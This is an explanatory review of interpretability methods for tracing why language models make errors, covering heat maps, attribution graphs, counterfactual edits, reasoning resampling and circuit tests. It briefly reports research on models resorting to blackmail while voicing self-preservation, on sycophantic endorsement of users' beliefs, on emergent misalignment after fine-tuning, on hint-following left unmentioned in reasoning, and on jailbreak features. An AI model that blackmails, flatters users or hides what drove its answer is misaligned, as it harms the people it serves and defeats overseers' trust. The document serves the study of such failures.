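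In other cases the heat map did not help. A user asks for two names for a new tonic, each in double angle brackets, and tells the model to begin by repeating the request word for word. Qwen3-0.6B repeats the request correctly, but where it should then open the brackets it writes "First", the next word of the user's message, so it seems to have kept copying. Δ is 5.25, which makes "First" about 190 times as probable as the brackets. Yet the words in the prompt that call for brackets have substantial negative relevance, so the model has not simply overlooked them.

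In the attribution graph, support for the two tokens grew at similar rates up to layer 16. At layer 16, the relevance behind the brackets jumped from 6.72 to 14.0 and overtook the relevance behind "First". "First" then gained large amounts at layers 18, 20 and 23, while the brackets did so only at layers 22 and 24, so "First" finished ahead. The graph identifies layers 18, 20 and 23 as the ones to examine, but it can't show what they computed because each of its nodes is an entire internal state.

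This coarseness probably explains why many of the MATH errors remained unexplained even with a graph. In one case, Qwen3-0.6B has written that 1.0175 to the 20th power is about 1.4, and it picks 0 as the next digit instead of 1. No word in the prompt accounts for that error, and Tan and colleagues suggest that an explanation may require tracing the calculation through individual neurons. In another MATH case, most of the relevance came from the start-of-text marker and very little from the reasoning so far. They interpret this as a bias built into the model. However, the marker tends to collect a lot of relevance whatever the prompt, so they leave it out of their heat maps.

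### How far to trust the heat maps

Tan and colleagues checked the heat maps by masking the highest-scoring tokens one at a time until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. On 60 random failures, AttnLRP needed an average of 1.7 masked tokens and another LRP variant needed 2.0, and both succeeded every time. The plain gradient method needed 3.7 and succeeded in 96.7% of cases. So the high-scoring tokens do affect the error, and LRP finds them in fewer steps. However, the published comparison doesn't include masking randomly chosen tokens, and the test counts any change away from the wrong token as a success, even if the new choice is also wrong.

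The choice of contrast token seems to make only a modest difference. In a test of three other contrast tokens on each of 12 failures, an average of 7.5 of the ten tokens that contributed most to the error stayed the same.

Human judgment is less reliable. Two annotators decided independently whether the heat map, only the graph, or neither explained each failure. At first they agreed on 71% of IFEval cases, 50% of MATH cases and 47% of EvalPlus cases. They agreed on which pattern a failure showed in 39%, 40% and 58% of cases, respectively. Two people picking at random from three labels would agree about a third of the time. After the annotators discussed their criteria, agreement on EvalPlus rose to 88% for the explanation and 83% for the pattern, so people can learn to apply the labels consistently, though consistent labels can still be wrong.

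Larger models fixed most of the smaller model's IFEval errors, and in those cases the relevance of the instruction, the rest of the request and the answer so far all became negative. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models attend better to what the user asked. Some of the change follows from arithmetic, because relevance adds up roughly to Δ, which is negative when a model gets the answer right. The arithmetic doesn't determine where the relevance turns negative, so the instruction's clear contribution to the change is informative.

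This evidence bears only indirectly on rare errors because it comes from small models that fail often. A model that regularly overlooks instructions may do so for reasons largely unrelated to why a much better model overlooks one in a hundred. Selection would also work differently in a better model. A model that usually gets a kind of question right can probably finish correctly once it has the right token, so more of its errors should have a usable contrast token. But some of its errors may be near ties, which the rule that Δ must exceed 1 excludes.

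### Tracing features in a hallucination

A graph made of features can show more than a graph made of whole internal states, because a feature may correspond to a concept that people can name. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic builds such graphs. Anthropic first trains a cross-layer transcoder, which replaces all of a model's MLPs with features. Each feature reads the internal state at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones.

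For a particular prompt, they then make two adjustments. They add "error nodes" that supply whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, so that the outputs match the original model's exactly. They also freeze the attention weights at the values they had in the real run. With these fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a multiplication:

edge from s to t = activity of s × weight from s to t.

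A feature's total input is the sum of the contributions from its sources. For example, a source with activity 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1. Even for a short prompt, a graph can have millions of edges. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and causes about a 20% drop in the share of the behavior explained.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. One case is a natural error. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the 2025 paper, the model said that it could not confidently name one.

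Lindsey and colleagues had worked out the mechanism on simpler questions about which sport a person plays. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default in any conversation with a user and makes the model more likely to decline. When the question is about an invented person, Michael Batkin, these features stay active and the model responds with an apology. When it is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features that respond to well-known people and to questions with known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers basketball. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

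On the Karpathy question, several of the same "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. The name was familiar, so these features suppressed the default refusal even though the model lacked the information to name one of his papers correctly. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes this as a misfire of a circuit that normally works. When the researchers inhibited the "known" features strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model declined to answer.

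This explanation is much more useful than a heat map, which would presumably have highlighted the name Karpathy without showing how it affected the answer. It identifies an intermediate signal, explains why that signal is usually helpful, and includes an intervention that removes the error. It explains why the model answered at all, but it gives only a general reason for the choice of this particular title, which is that a famous deep learning paper is a plausible guess for a deep learning researcher.

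Some of the experiments went against the account. Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question was not enough to make the model refuse. More generally, the interventions had to be very strong compared with the features' natural activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. A very strong intervention can also change an output through a route the model would never normally use, so removing the error this way is weaker evidence than removing it with a small intervention would be. The evidence also covers only one error on one question, and there is no estimate of how often the mechanism fails.

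### Where feature graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. That figure is not a reliable estimate for rare errors, because the prompts were not a random sample of the model's mistakes and several known weaknesses of the method are likely to matter more on errors than on typical answers.

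One weakness is that the method freezes the attention weights, so its graphs don't explain why a head attended to a particular word. When the text is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but it leaves out how the model found the right word to copy. On the hospital prompt, a graph could show that a head copied "Courtney" to the output, but it would leave out why the head attended to that name, which is where the error lies. An extension of the method in July 2025 began to break down attention as well.

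Another weakness is that the transcoder, which learns from ordinary text, does worst on unusual input. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a malware request written in scrambled capital letters. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, which have no inputs and no interpretation, so nobody could trace why the model refused. If a model tends to err on unusual prompts, the graphs of its errors will often be the least complete.

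The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, and in the Karpathy case the whole explanation depends on features that should have been active and weren't. The researchers knew to look for them only because they had compared known names with unknown ones. For a new error, an investigator would need a similar pair of prompts or a good guess.

The published checks of the method provide little evidence about errors. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs in an 18-layer test model with the transcoder, without error nodes, and the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of prompts. They used only prompts on which the original model had predicted the right token, so the test doesn't measure how well the transcoder reproduces wrong predictions. They also compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first, and found a rank correlation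 of 0.72. That supports using the graphs to decide which experiments to run, but the correlation is too weak to establish the cause of a single error without running them.

Another obstacle has been the time people need to understand these graphs, which in March 2025 was a few hours for a prompt of only tens of words. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that lets outsiders build the graphs for popular open models. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated the interpretation. The system describes each feature by what activates it and what it influences, groups features with similar roles, and has a language model write and score an explanation for each group. It recovered interpretable circuits on tasks that people had already analyzed. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it also found groups of features responsible for a jailbreak that elicited harmful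 advice, and steering those groups changed the behavior.

Automation makes it feasible to examine every error in a collection, including rare ones that a researcher would be unlikely to choose for a case study. But most tools for finding circuits were not designed to trace errors to their causes. *RESCUE* (2026), a paper on repairing model errors, points out that the methods that scale well aim instead to preserve a model's behavior.

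### Comparing good and bad answers to the same prompt

When an error is rare across samples, the same prompt supplies both good and bad answers, which makes for a natural comparison. Dupre la Tour and Mossing, who work at OpenAI, used it to look for the causes of misaligned answers. They worked with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal state as a few active features out of a large set, typically 2 million in their case. For each feature they estimated how much less probable an answer would become if the feature returned to its average activity:

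attribution = −(slope of the loss along the feature's direction) × (activity − average activity).

The loss is low when the answer is probable, so a feature scores highly if it is unusually active and increasing it makes the answer more likely. This score was calculated over the prompt's tokens for a bad answer and for a good one, and one was subtracted from the other.

Both answers follow the same prompt, so the model's activity on the prompt is the same in both calculations and only the slopes differ. Subtracting one result from the other therefore identifies the features of that activity that favor the bad answer over the good one.

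Their first case, with 35 pairs of answers, was a model that became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning taught it to give inaccurate health information. The second, with 148 pairs, was a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. In each case they took the 100 features with the largest attribution difference and steered models with them one at a time. More of these features changed the behavior than the 100 features whose activity differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. So attribution is a better guide to causes than a large difference in activity.

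The same feature ranked first in both cases. It responds to emotionally charged political writing, and steering with it produces aggressive, inflammatory text. It also induced each bad behavior more strongly than any other feature, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Few people would have guessed this connection, which is a good argument for searching without a hypothesis.

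The method averages over many pairs to reduce noise, so it finds what bad answers of one kind have in common. If 34 of the 35 bad answers had one cause and the last had another, the average would mostly reflect the first cause. To study a single rare error, one could sample many good and bad answers to the prompt that produced it and average over those. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, collecting 35 bad answers takes about 35,000 runs.

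### Testing attribution against random networks

A more basic objection is that attribution can produce a convincing result when there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity that predicted whether a photograph was emotional. It tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some locations passed by chance.

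The paper collects similar results from interpretability. Heat maps for image classifiers can still look sensible after researchers replace the network's trained weights with random ones. Sparse autoencoders find apparently meaningful features in transformers with random weights, and circuit searches find circuits in them. In one of the paper's own experiments, probes trained on BERT, an older language model, detected whether a film review was positive better than guessing at every layer. But at no layer did they do significantly better than probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Much of the information was already in the review's words, and even a random network passes it on.

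A heat map of an error is open to the same doubt. It always has a highest-scoring token, and in a GAIA2 prompt of 12,000 tokens one of the top few will often suggest a story. The proposed control is to run exactly the same analysis on networks that lack the mechanism in question and see how often the result is as strong. With B such networks,

p = (1 + number of control results at least as strong as the real one) / (B + 1).

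If 4 out of 100 control networks do as well as the real one, p is 5/101, or just under 0.05. Twenty controls are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them does as well as the real network. The researcher has to decide in advance what "strong" means. For attribution, the paper suggests using the correlation between the attribution scores and the effects of actual interventions.

A completely random network shows only whether the result depends on training at all, so the paper also recommends controls that test other things, such as randomizing a single block of layers, rotating the internal states at random, shuffling the labels, or using a checkpoint from partway through training. These controls take little compute, and most need no retraining.

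When errors are rare, the model's many correct answers provide another control. To test whether Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma because the word "commas" had too little influence, one could calculate that word's relevance in 99 similar prompts where the model obeyed the ban on commas. If the relevance was as low or lower in 40 of them, then p is 41/100, and weak influence does not distinguish the failure from the successes. This is a stricter test than comparing Qwen3-0.6B with a larger model, because prompts to the same model can differ much less than two models do.

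Controls of this kind can't distinguish between two explanations that both fit. The paper's example is a system that copies its input to A and to B and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces every output, and so does a circuit with only B. More data on ordinary inputs can't separate them, nor can a preference for simpler circuits, but an intervention can. If someone sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the real system outputs 1, while the circuit with only B outputs 0. Language models have many such duplicate routes, including the backup heads in GPT-2 small. When researchers can't narrow the explanations down to one, the paper recommends reporting all those that fit, along with their uncertainty.

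It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. Most attributions of single errors are exploratory. The heat map for the comma, for example, suggests the experiment of rewriting the instruction without the word "commas" to see whether the comma goes away.

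## Changing the prompt or the reasoning to see what removes the error

Outsiders can test whether rewriting an instruction removes an error even on closed models, because the test requires no access to the network's internals. If a small edit removes the error, the two prompts form a counterfactual explanation, which identifies a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations for people affected by automated decisions, who can find them useful without knowing how the system works. In their example, someone with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan and told that they would have received it with an income of £45,000.

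### Finding the smallest change

Wachter and colleagues look for the edited input x′ that minimizes

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here x is the original input, x′ is the edited input, f(x′) is the model's output on x′, y′ is the desired output, and d is the distance between x and x′. The first term penalizes outputs far from y′, and the second penalizes large edits. The search is repeated with increasing λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

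The result depends heavily on the distance measure d. Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small network that predicted law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. With ordinary squared distance, some of the "closest" students had impossible grade averages, such as −1.6 and 8.4. They recommend instead dividing the absolute change in each variable by that variable's typical spread, then adding up the results. This tends to leave most variables unchanged, which makes the explanation easier to read.

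For text, the "smallest" edit can mean the one that changes the fewest words or the one that changes the meaning least. These can conflict. Deleting "not", for example, removes only one word but reverses the sentence. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) instead defines an edit as minimal if no part of it would be enough on its own to remove the error. Because text can't change by tiny amounts, most methods propose whole edits and test them.

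*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) looked for small, fluent edits that made earlier language models give a chosen alternative answer, for example "on foot" instead of "by train". Polyjuice, a tool from 2021, generated varied and plausible edits. In *iFlip* (2026), Wang, Wang and Feldhus had a language model write an edit and then revise it using feedback such as attribution scores and the classifier's confidence, because single attempts often fail to change the prediction.

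These methods don't require an edit to leave the task essentially the same, but explaining an error does. If the task changes, a correct answer to the new prompt may only mean that the new question is easier.

### Measuring an edit's effect

If an error is rare across samples, rerunning the original prompt will usually make it disappear, so Goethals and colleagues compare error rates over many runs. A sound procedure starts with several edits that preserve the correct answer, including a few that should make no difference. The tester runs the original and each edited prompt equally often, in fresh conversations, and reports how the error rate changes.

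Suppose a user asks a model how much of a drug Anna needs, given that she weighs 44 lb and the dose is 15 mg per kilogram. She weighs about 20 kg, so the answer is 300 mg. Occasionally the model treats the 44 as kilograms and answers 660 mg. The counts below are invented.

| Prompt | Errors in 400 runs | Error rate | Reduction in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 | 6.0% | |
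| "Anna" becomes "Maria" | 21 | 5.25% | 0.75 (−2.4 to 3.9) |
| "44 lb" becomes "44 pounds" | 6 | 1.5% | 4.5 (1.9 to 7.1) |
| Dose rule comes before the weight | 9 | 2.25% | 3.75 (1.0 to 6.5) |

The intervals come from the usual approximation for two independent rates:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

For "pounds", the 95% interval is 0.045 ± 1.96 × 0.0133. Spelling out the unit and moving the dose rule both reduce the error rate. Changing the name has no detectable effect, although the test can't exclude a reduction of almost 4 percentage points. Giving the weight as 20 kg would probably remove the error and keep the answer at 300 mg. But it would also remove the unit conversion, so it would show where the error arises without showing why the model sometimes skips the conversion.

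Among 20 edits that have no effect, on average one will have a 95% interval for its effect that excludes zero, so the edit that looks best needs a second set of runs to confirm it. Much rarer errors need far more runs.

When an error is rare across inputs, running each edited prompt once at temperature 0 shows whether the error persists. It doesn't show how easily the answer would change under any other edit. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses 677 pairs of grade-school math problems that differ only in the characters' names or in how numbers are written, and counts how often a right answer becomes wrong. Judging an explanation of an error requires the reverse figure, the share of wrong answers that become right after a harmless edit. If changing names fixes 30 errors in 100, then a different edit fixing one error is weak evidence about that error's cause.

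Editing a prompt can fix an error by accident. *perturber* (2026) tested edits to multiple-choice science questions. One type of edit left every model's overall accuracy almost unchanged but changed about fifty answers per model, correcting some and introducing errors in others.

### Edits that mislead

Goethals and colleagues studied toxic text, a rare kind of output, by running 1,000 prompts 100 times each through two small open models and selecting the prompts that most often led to it. They then masked words in these prompts with underscores, first one at a time and then in combinations. Llama 3.1 8B produced toxic text in 9 of 100 runs on a prompt that mentions Steve Bannon, the news site Breitbart and a call to fly the Confederate flag. Masking "Under" or "Bannon" reduced this to 0, masking "call" to 1, and masking "published" or "high" to 2.

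These are five one-word explanations of the same behavior, even though "Under" is not an offensive word. Each may be true about what would have happened. If an output requires several conditions at once, removing any one of them will prevent it. But if either of two words is enough to cause an error, masking only one won't remove the error. This is one reason why, as Wachter and colleagues warn, a counterfactual that leaves a variable unchanged is not evidence that the variable was irrelevant.

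Some of the five effects may also be partly due to chance. The original count of 9 probably overstates the true rate, because the prompt was selected for its high count. The problem is clearer for the second model, OLMo, which produced toxic text in 6 of 100 runs of the same prompt. A word counted as an explanation if the count was below 5 when that word was masked. If the true rate is 6% and masking has no effect, the count will still be below 5 about 28% of the time.

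The underscores are also a problem because a sentence with a blank is unusual, and the model may react to the blank itself. Wachter and colleagues stress that a counterfactual should be a possible input as well as a close one. It is safer to substitute an ordinary word, such as another object for the bone in the hospital prompt. Building matched inputs is much harder for an agent that works on live websites.

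The best way to check a suspected cause is to test whether it matters on new prompts. Goethals and colleagues did this in another case study, in which models continued news headlines and a classifier judged the political leaning of the continuations. They took the 100 headlines they had not yet analyzed that contained the most words from their 20 strongest explanations. OLMo's continuations of these headlines were right-leaning 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. Replacing those words with synonyms lowered the rate from 49.8% to 31.4%. This is good evidence that the words matter, at least on average. A similar test on toxicity was inconclusive. Prompts built from words in the explanations led to toxic text 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.3% for prompts built from any words in the toxic prompts, but the standard error of the difference is about 2 percentage points.

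In the dosing example, one could also run the test in reverse by changing "pounds" to "lb" in prompts that the model reliably gets right. If errors start to appear, the evidence that the abbreviation causes them becomes much stronger.

### Resampling from each step

Models that reason at length before answering offer another place to intervene. Resampling keeps a failed run up to a certain step and generates the rest again many times. Let rᵢ be the share of continuations after step i that end in the same error. Before the first step this is the prompt's ordinary error rate, r₀, and after the last of N steps it is 1, so

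(r₁ − r₀) + (r₂ − r₁) + … + (r_N − r_{N−1}) = 1 − r₀.

If a prompt produces an error 1% of the time, the probability of an error must rise from 1% to 100% during a failed run. Resampling from different points in the run shows where it rises.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied this to single sentences in the reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They chose ten difficult mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, and the researchers generated 100 continuations at each sentence.

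A regenerated sentence often repeats the original in other words, which reveals little about whether the original mattered. Bogdan and colleagues therefore keep only the continuations in which the replacement has a clearly different meaning:

importance of S = KL divergence between (answers when a different sentence replaces S) and (answers when S stays).

KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. By this measure, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt and backtracked had more influence than sentences that carried out calculations. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began by reasoning that five base-16 digits need four binary digits each, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. The chance of a correct answer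 fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal first. An older method, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer immediately, misses this rise because the model has not yet done the conversion.

An error can also begin at a single word. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) resampled GPT-3.5's answers token by token, trying every alternative token with a probability of at least 5% and generating 30 continuations from each. One question asked for an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until token 34, where the model wrote "Mia". Nearly all continuations after that token ended with the wrong actress. Mia Sara was born on June 19, but in 1967. Resampling like this also identifies the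 wrong token and the contrast token required for attribution.

Bigelow and colleagues found at least one abrupt change in 43% of answers on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and in none on a simple coin-flipping task. Some changes occurred at tokens as uninformative as an opening parenthesis. The analysis used about a million tokens per answer, so it covered only about 30 questions per task.

Small samples can create false turning points. With 100 continuations per sentence and a risk of error near 50%, two neighboring estimates will differ by more than 14 percentage points about 5% of the time even if nothing has changed. In a solution of 144 sentences, that would produce about seven false jumps. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the problem on two 8-billion-parameter models. With hundreds of continuations at each point, most of the apparent jumps disappeared and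 a few sharp ones remained. The noise shrank with the square root of the number of continuations, so halving it takes four times as many continuations.

They also developed a cheaper method that detects likely turning points and pools the data between them. With 30 continuations per point, it was about as accurate as raw data from 100, though it was slightly less accurate than unsmoothed data at the largest jumps. Resampling only every 16 tokens saved money but effectively missed the turning points.

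Rare errors are harder to study this way than the problems in Bogdan and colleagues' paper. An early step might quadruple the risk of an error, from 1% to 4%, but 100 continuations would often fail to show the increase. Later steps, where the risk rises toward 100%, are easier to find.

### Whether errors begin at one step

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model's wrong solutions to competition mathematics problems usually went wrong early. They had a stronger model label each segment of the reasoning as valid or invalid, with human checks. Over 85% of the shifts from valid to invalid reasoning came in the first 30% of the text. But Zhu and colleagues also report that failed solutions continue for much longer after the first mistake. The extra length makes the mistake look earlier as a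 share of the whole, which partly explains the 85% figure.

In more than 20% of the failures, at least one continuation resampled from the last valid segment reached the right answer. That share depends on the number of continuations sampled. It should be close to 100% for an error that is rare across samples, because the prompt alone usually leads to a correct answer.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, argue that one can't judge a reasoning step on its own because its effect depends on what earlier steps established. They represent the reasoning as a tree of states that the model creates, checks, abandons or revisits. Knowing the state before a step helped distinguish steps where a failure occurred from similar steps where it could have occurred but didn't.

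Some errors have no single starting point, so someone searching the reasoning for one bad step would probably find only random variation. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favors B. They selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of that answer by at least 10 points. For each question, they took a run that followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied the first sentence of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint, then the first two, and so on, and generated 100 continuations each time. The wrong answer usually became gradually more likely. The hint seems to have slightly biased many small choices. For example, the word "Wait", which often signals a change of mind, appeared 30% less often.

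Macar and colleagues also compared ways of editing the reasoning itself, in scenarios where models sometimes resort to blackmail. They inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern. Sentences written by hand or copied from other runs had little effect. Sentences with similar meaning that the model generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. So a step may matter even if a handwritten edit to it changes nothing, because the inserted sentence may have had no effect only because it didn't fit the model's reasoning.

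When a researcher deletes a step, the model may write the same thing again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore resample until the idea no longer reappears, and only then measure the effect. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four rounds, and removing them hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. Anyone who read only the original reasoning would have found those statements a convincing explanation for the blackmail.

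### Asking the model what went wrong

Models often fail to identify the smallest edit that would change their answer, although asking them would take much less work than testing edits. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on simple predictions, such as whether a person earns over $50,000 given their age and education. They ran the models on every possible combination of inputs, so they knew the smallest change that would flip each prediction. When they asked for any change that would flip it, OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time but changed far more than necessary. When they asked for the smallest change, most of the models' suggestions were too small to work. On the income task, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. Across all tasks, the models identified a smallest working change only 15% of the time.

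Earlier conversation can also affect the result, so the edited prompt should be tested in a fresh context. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025), one model's edits worked 84% of the time in a fresh context and 32% when the earlier instructions were still present. On another task, the same model's rates were 61% and 87%, respectively.

Explanations in ordinary language do better. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps another model predict its answers to similar questions. Their measure is

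gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The gain from an explanation is the share of mistakes it removes, so raising accuracy from 70% to 80% is a gain of 33%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer produced gains only 2 to 4 points lower, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on any special access a model has to its own workings.

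Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

These results concern ordinary judgments. The measure would be unstable for rare errors. When errors are rare, a predictor that always expects the right answer is already almost always correct, so an explanation can barely improve its predictions.

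*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) told six leading models who had actually written a text, then asked them to explain their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical, mentioning stereotypes in 68 of its 114 explanations. It also had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence in the blind version of the task. The paper concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a record of what produced the judgment. However, the self-criticism could be accurate if the model does rely heavily on stereotypes. Settling this would require removing the cues that the model cites and running the task again. The invented dosing counts would support an explanation that attributed the error to the abbreviation "lb", but not one that attributed it to the patient's name.

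## Testing whether a circuit found on correct answers reproduces the errors

If a circuit found on prompts that the model nearly always gets right also reproduces the model's wrong answers, the explanation of the successes covers the errors too. If the circuit gives the right answer where the model errs, the cause of the error probably lies in something the circuit leaves out. Zhang and colleagues tested this on several tasks, and nearly every circuit failed to reproduce GPT-2 small's errors on IOI.

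### How researchers find a circuit and score it

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by working backward from the output. They ran GPT-2 small on an ordinary prompt, but replaced what one attention head sends to one destination with its activity on a prompt containing three different names. If the average logit difference fell sharply, that head mattered to that destination. Using this method, called path patching, they first found the Name Movers, which write directly to the output, then the S-Inhibition heads that influence them, and then the heads that detect the repeated name.

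To test the finished circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activity of every head outside it with that head's average over three-name prompts with the same template. This mean ablation removes information about which name occurs twice but keeps the grammar of the sentence. The average logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right name, scored about as well, so this test was easy to pass. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and the largest gap they found between the two logit differences was 3.09.

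Later methods automate the search. ACDC removes one connection at a time and leaves it out if the output hardly changes. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once and keeps those with the largest effects. Edge Pruning trains an adjustable gate on each connection, with a penalty for leaving gates open.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, point out that such methods usually rank parts by an average:

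importance of a part = average over prompts of the effect of replacing its activity.

They calculated the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on individual IOI prompts and found that it varied widely from prompt to prompt. Suppose one connection lowers the logit difference by 2 whenever the model errs and has no effect otherwise. If 135 of 13,000 prompts are errors, its average effect is only 0.02. A connection with an effect of 0.05 on every prompt would rank higher, even though removing it would change hardly any answers.

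The usual score for a circuit is also hard to apply to a single error. It compares the prompt with a corrupted version that calls for a different answer:

faithfulness = change in the circuit's output / change in the model's output.

Faithfulness divides the change in the circuit's output by the change in the model's. If the model's output changes by 0.1 and the circuit's by 0.5, faithfulness is 5, which looks very poor even though the two changes differ by only 0.4. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that most of the extremely poor scores on individual prompts come from this division rather than from defects in the circuit. This is a good reason to compare the circuit's answers with the model's instead of relying on the ratio.

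### Correct agreement and error agreement in GPT-2 small

M(x) is the model's answer to prompt x, C(x) is the circuit's answer, and y(x) is the correct answer. Correct agreement is the fraction of prompts with M(x) = y(x) for which C(x) = M(x). Error agreement is the same fraction for prompts with M(x) ≠ y(x).

Zhang and colleagues scored four kinds of IOI circuit on all 884 errors from their 100,000 prompts and on a sample of 10,000 correct answers. In the table, faithfulness is an average, scaled so that the full model scores 1 and an empty circuit scores 0. The last column uses resample ablation, which takes the replacement activity from one three-name prompt instead of an average.

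| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness (mean ablation) | Correct agreement (mean ablation) | Error agreement (mean ablation) | Error agreement (resample ablation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published by Wang and colleagues | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% | 17.6% |

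A rule that always picks the name mentioned once would have 100% correct agreement and 0% error agreement. The published circuit's error agreement is closer to that rule's than to GPT-2 small's, even though the circuit gives the same answer as the model on about 98.8% of all prompts. The EAP-IG circuit has the highest error agreement, but it contains a fifth of the model's connections and still fails to reproduce more than half of the errors under mean ablation.

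All three automated search methods tried to match the model's full output, right or wrong, and never used the correct answers, so they did not directly favor them. The published circuit's error agreement fell to 10.0% when Zhang and colleagues replaced the ablated activity with constants trained to bring the circuit's output as close as possible to the model's.

Error agreement is higher under resample ablation, partly because the circuit gives the wrong name more often overall. With this ablation, the published circuit errs on almost 9% of the prompts that the model gets right. So an error agreement figure means little without the correct agreement and the type of ablation.

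### Tasks on which the model errs more often

In the docstring task, a four-layer model receives the first line of a Python function, which lists its arguments, and then documentation that describes the first few. The model has to name the next argument, and Zhang and colleagues compare 14 candidates. The model is wrong on 3,536 of 10,000 prompts.

Under mean ablation, the less faithful of the four circuits tested reproduced more of the errors. Their faithfulness scores were 1.02, 0.99, 0.73 and 0.65, and they reproduced 36%, 37%, 53% and 69% of the errors, respectively. The least faithful, an EAP-IG circuit with 500 connections, reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers. Anyone choosing among the four by average score would have rejected the circuit that best reproduced the errors. However, four circuits are too few to establish a rule, and the pattern did not hold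 under the other kinds of ablation.

A small gap between the two agreement rates can also mean that the circuit reproduces the model's correct answers poorly. For the hand-built docstring circuit, switching to resample ablation narrowed the gap from 41 points to 8, mainly because agreement on correct answers dropped from 77.1% to 47.2%. With 14 candidates, a circuit can also choose a different wrong answer from the model's. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how often the circuit gives any wrong answer where the model errs, alongside how often it gives the same wrong answer.

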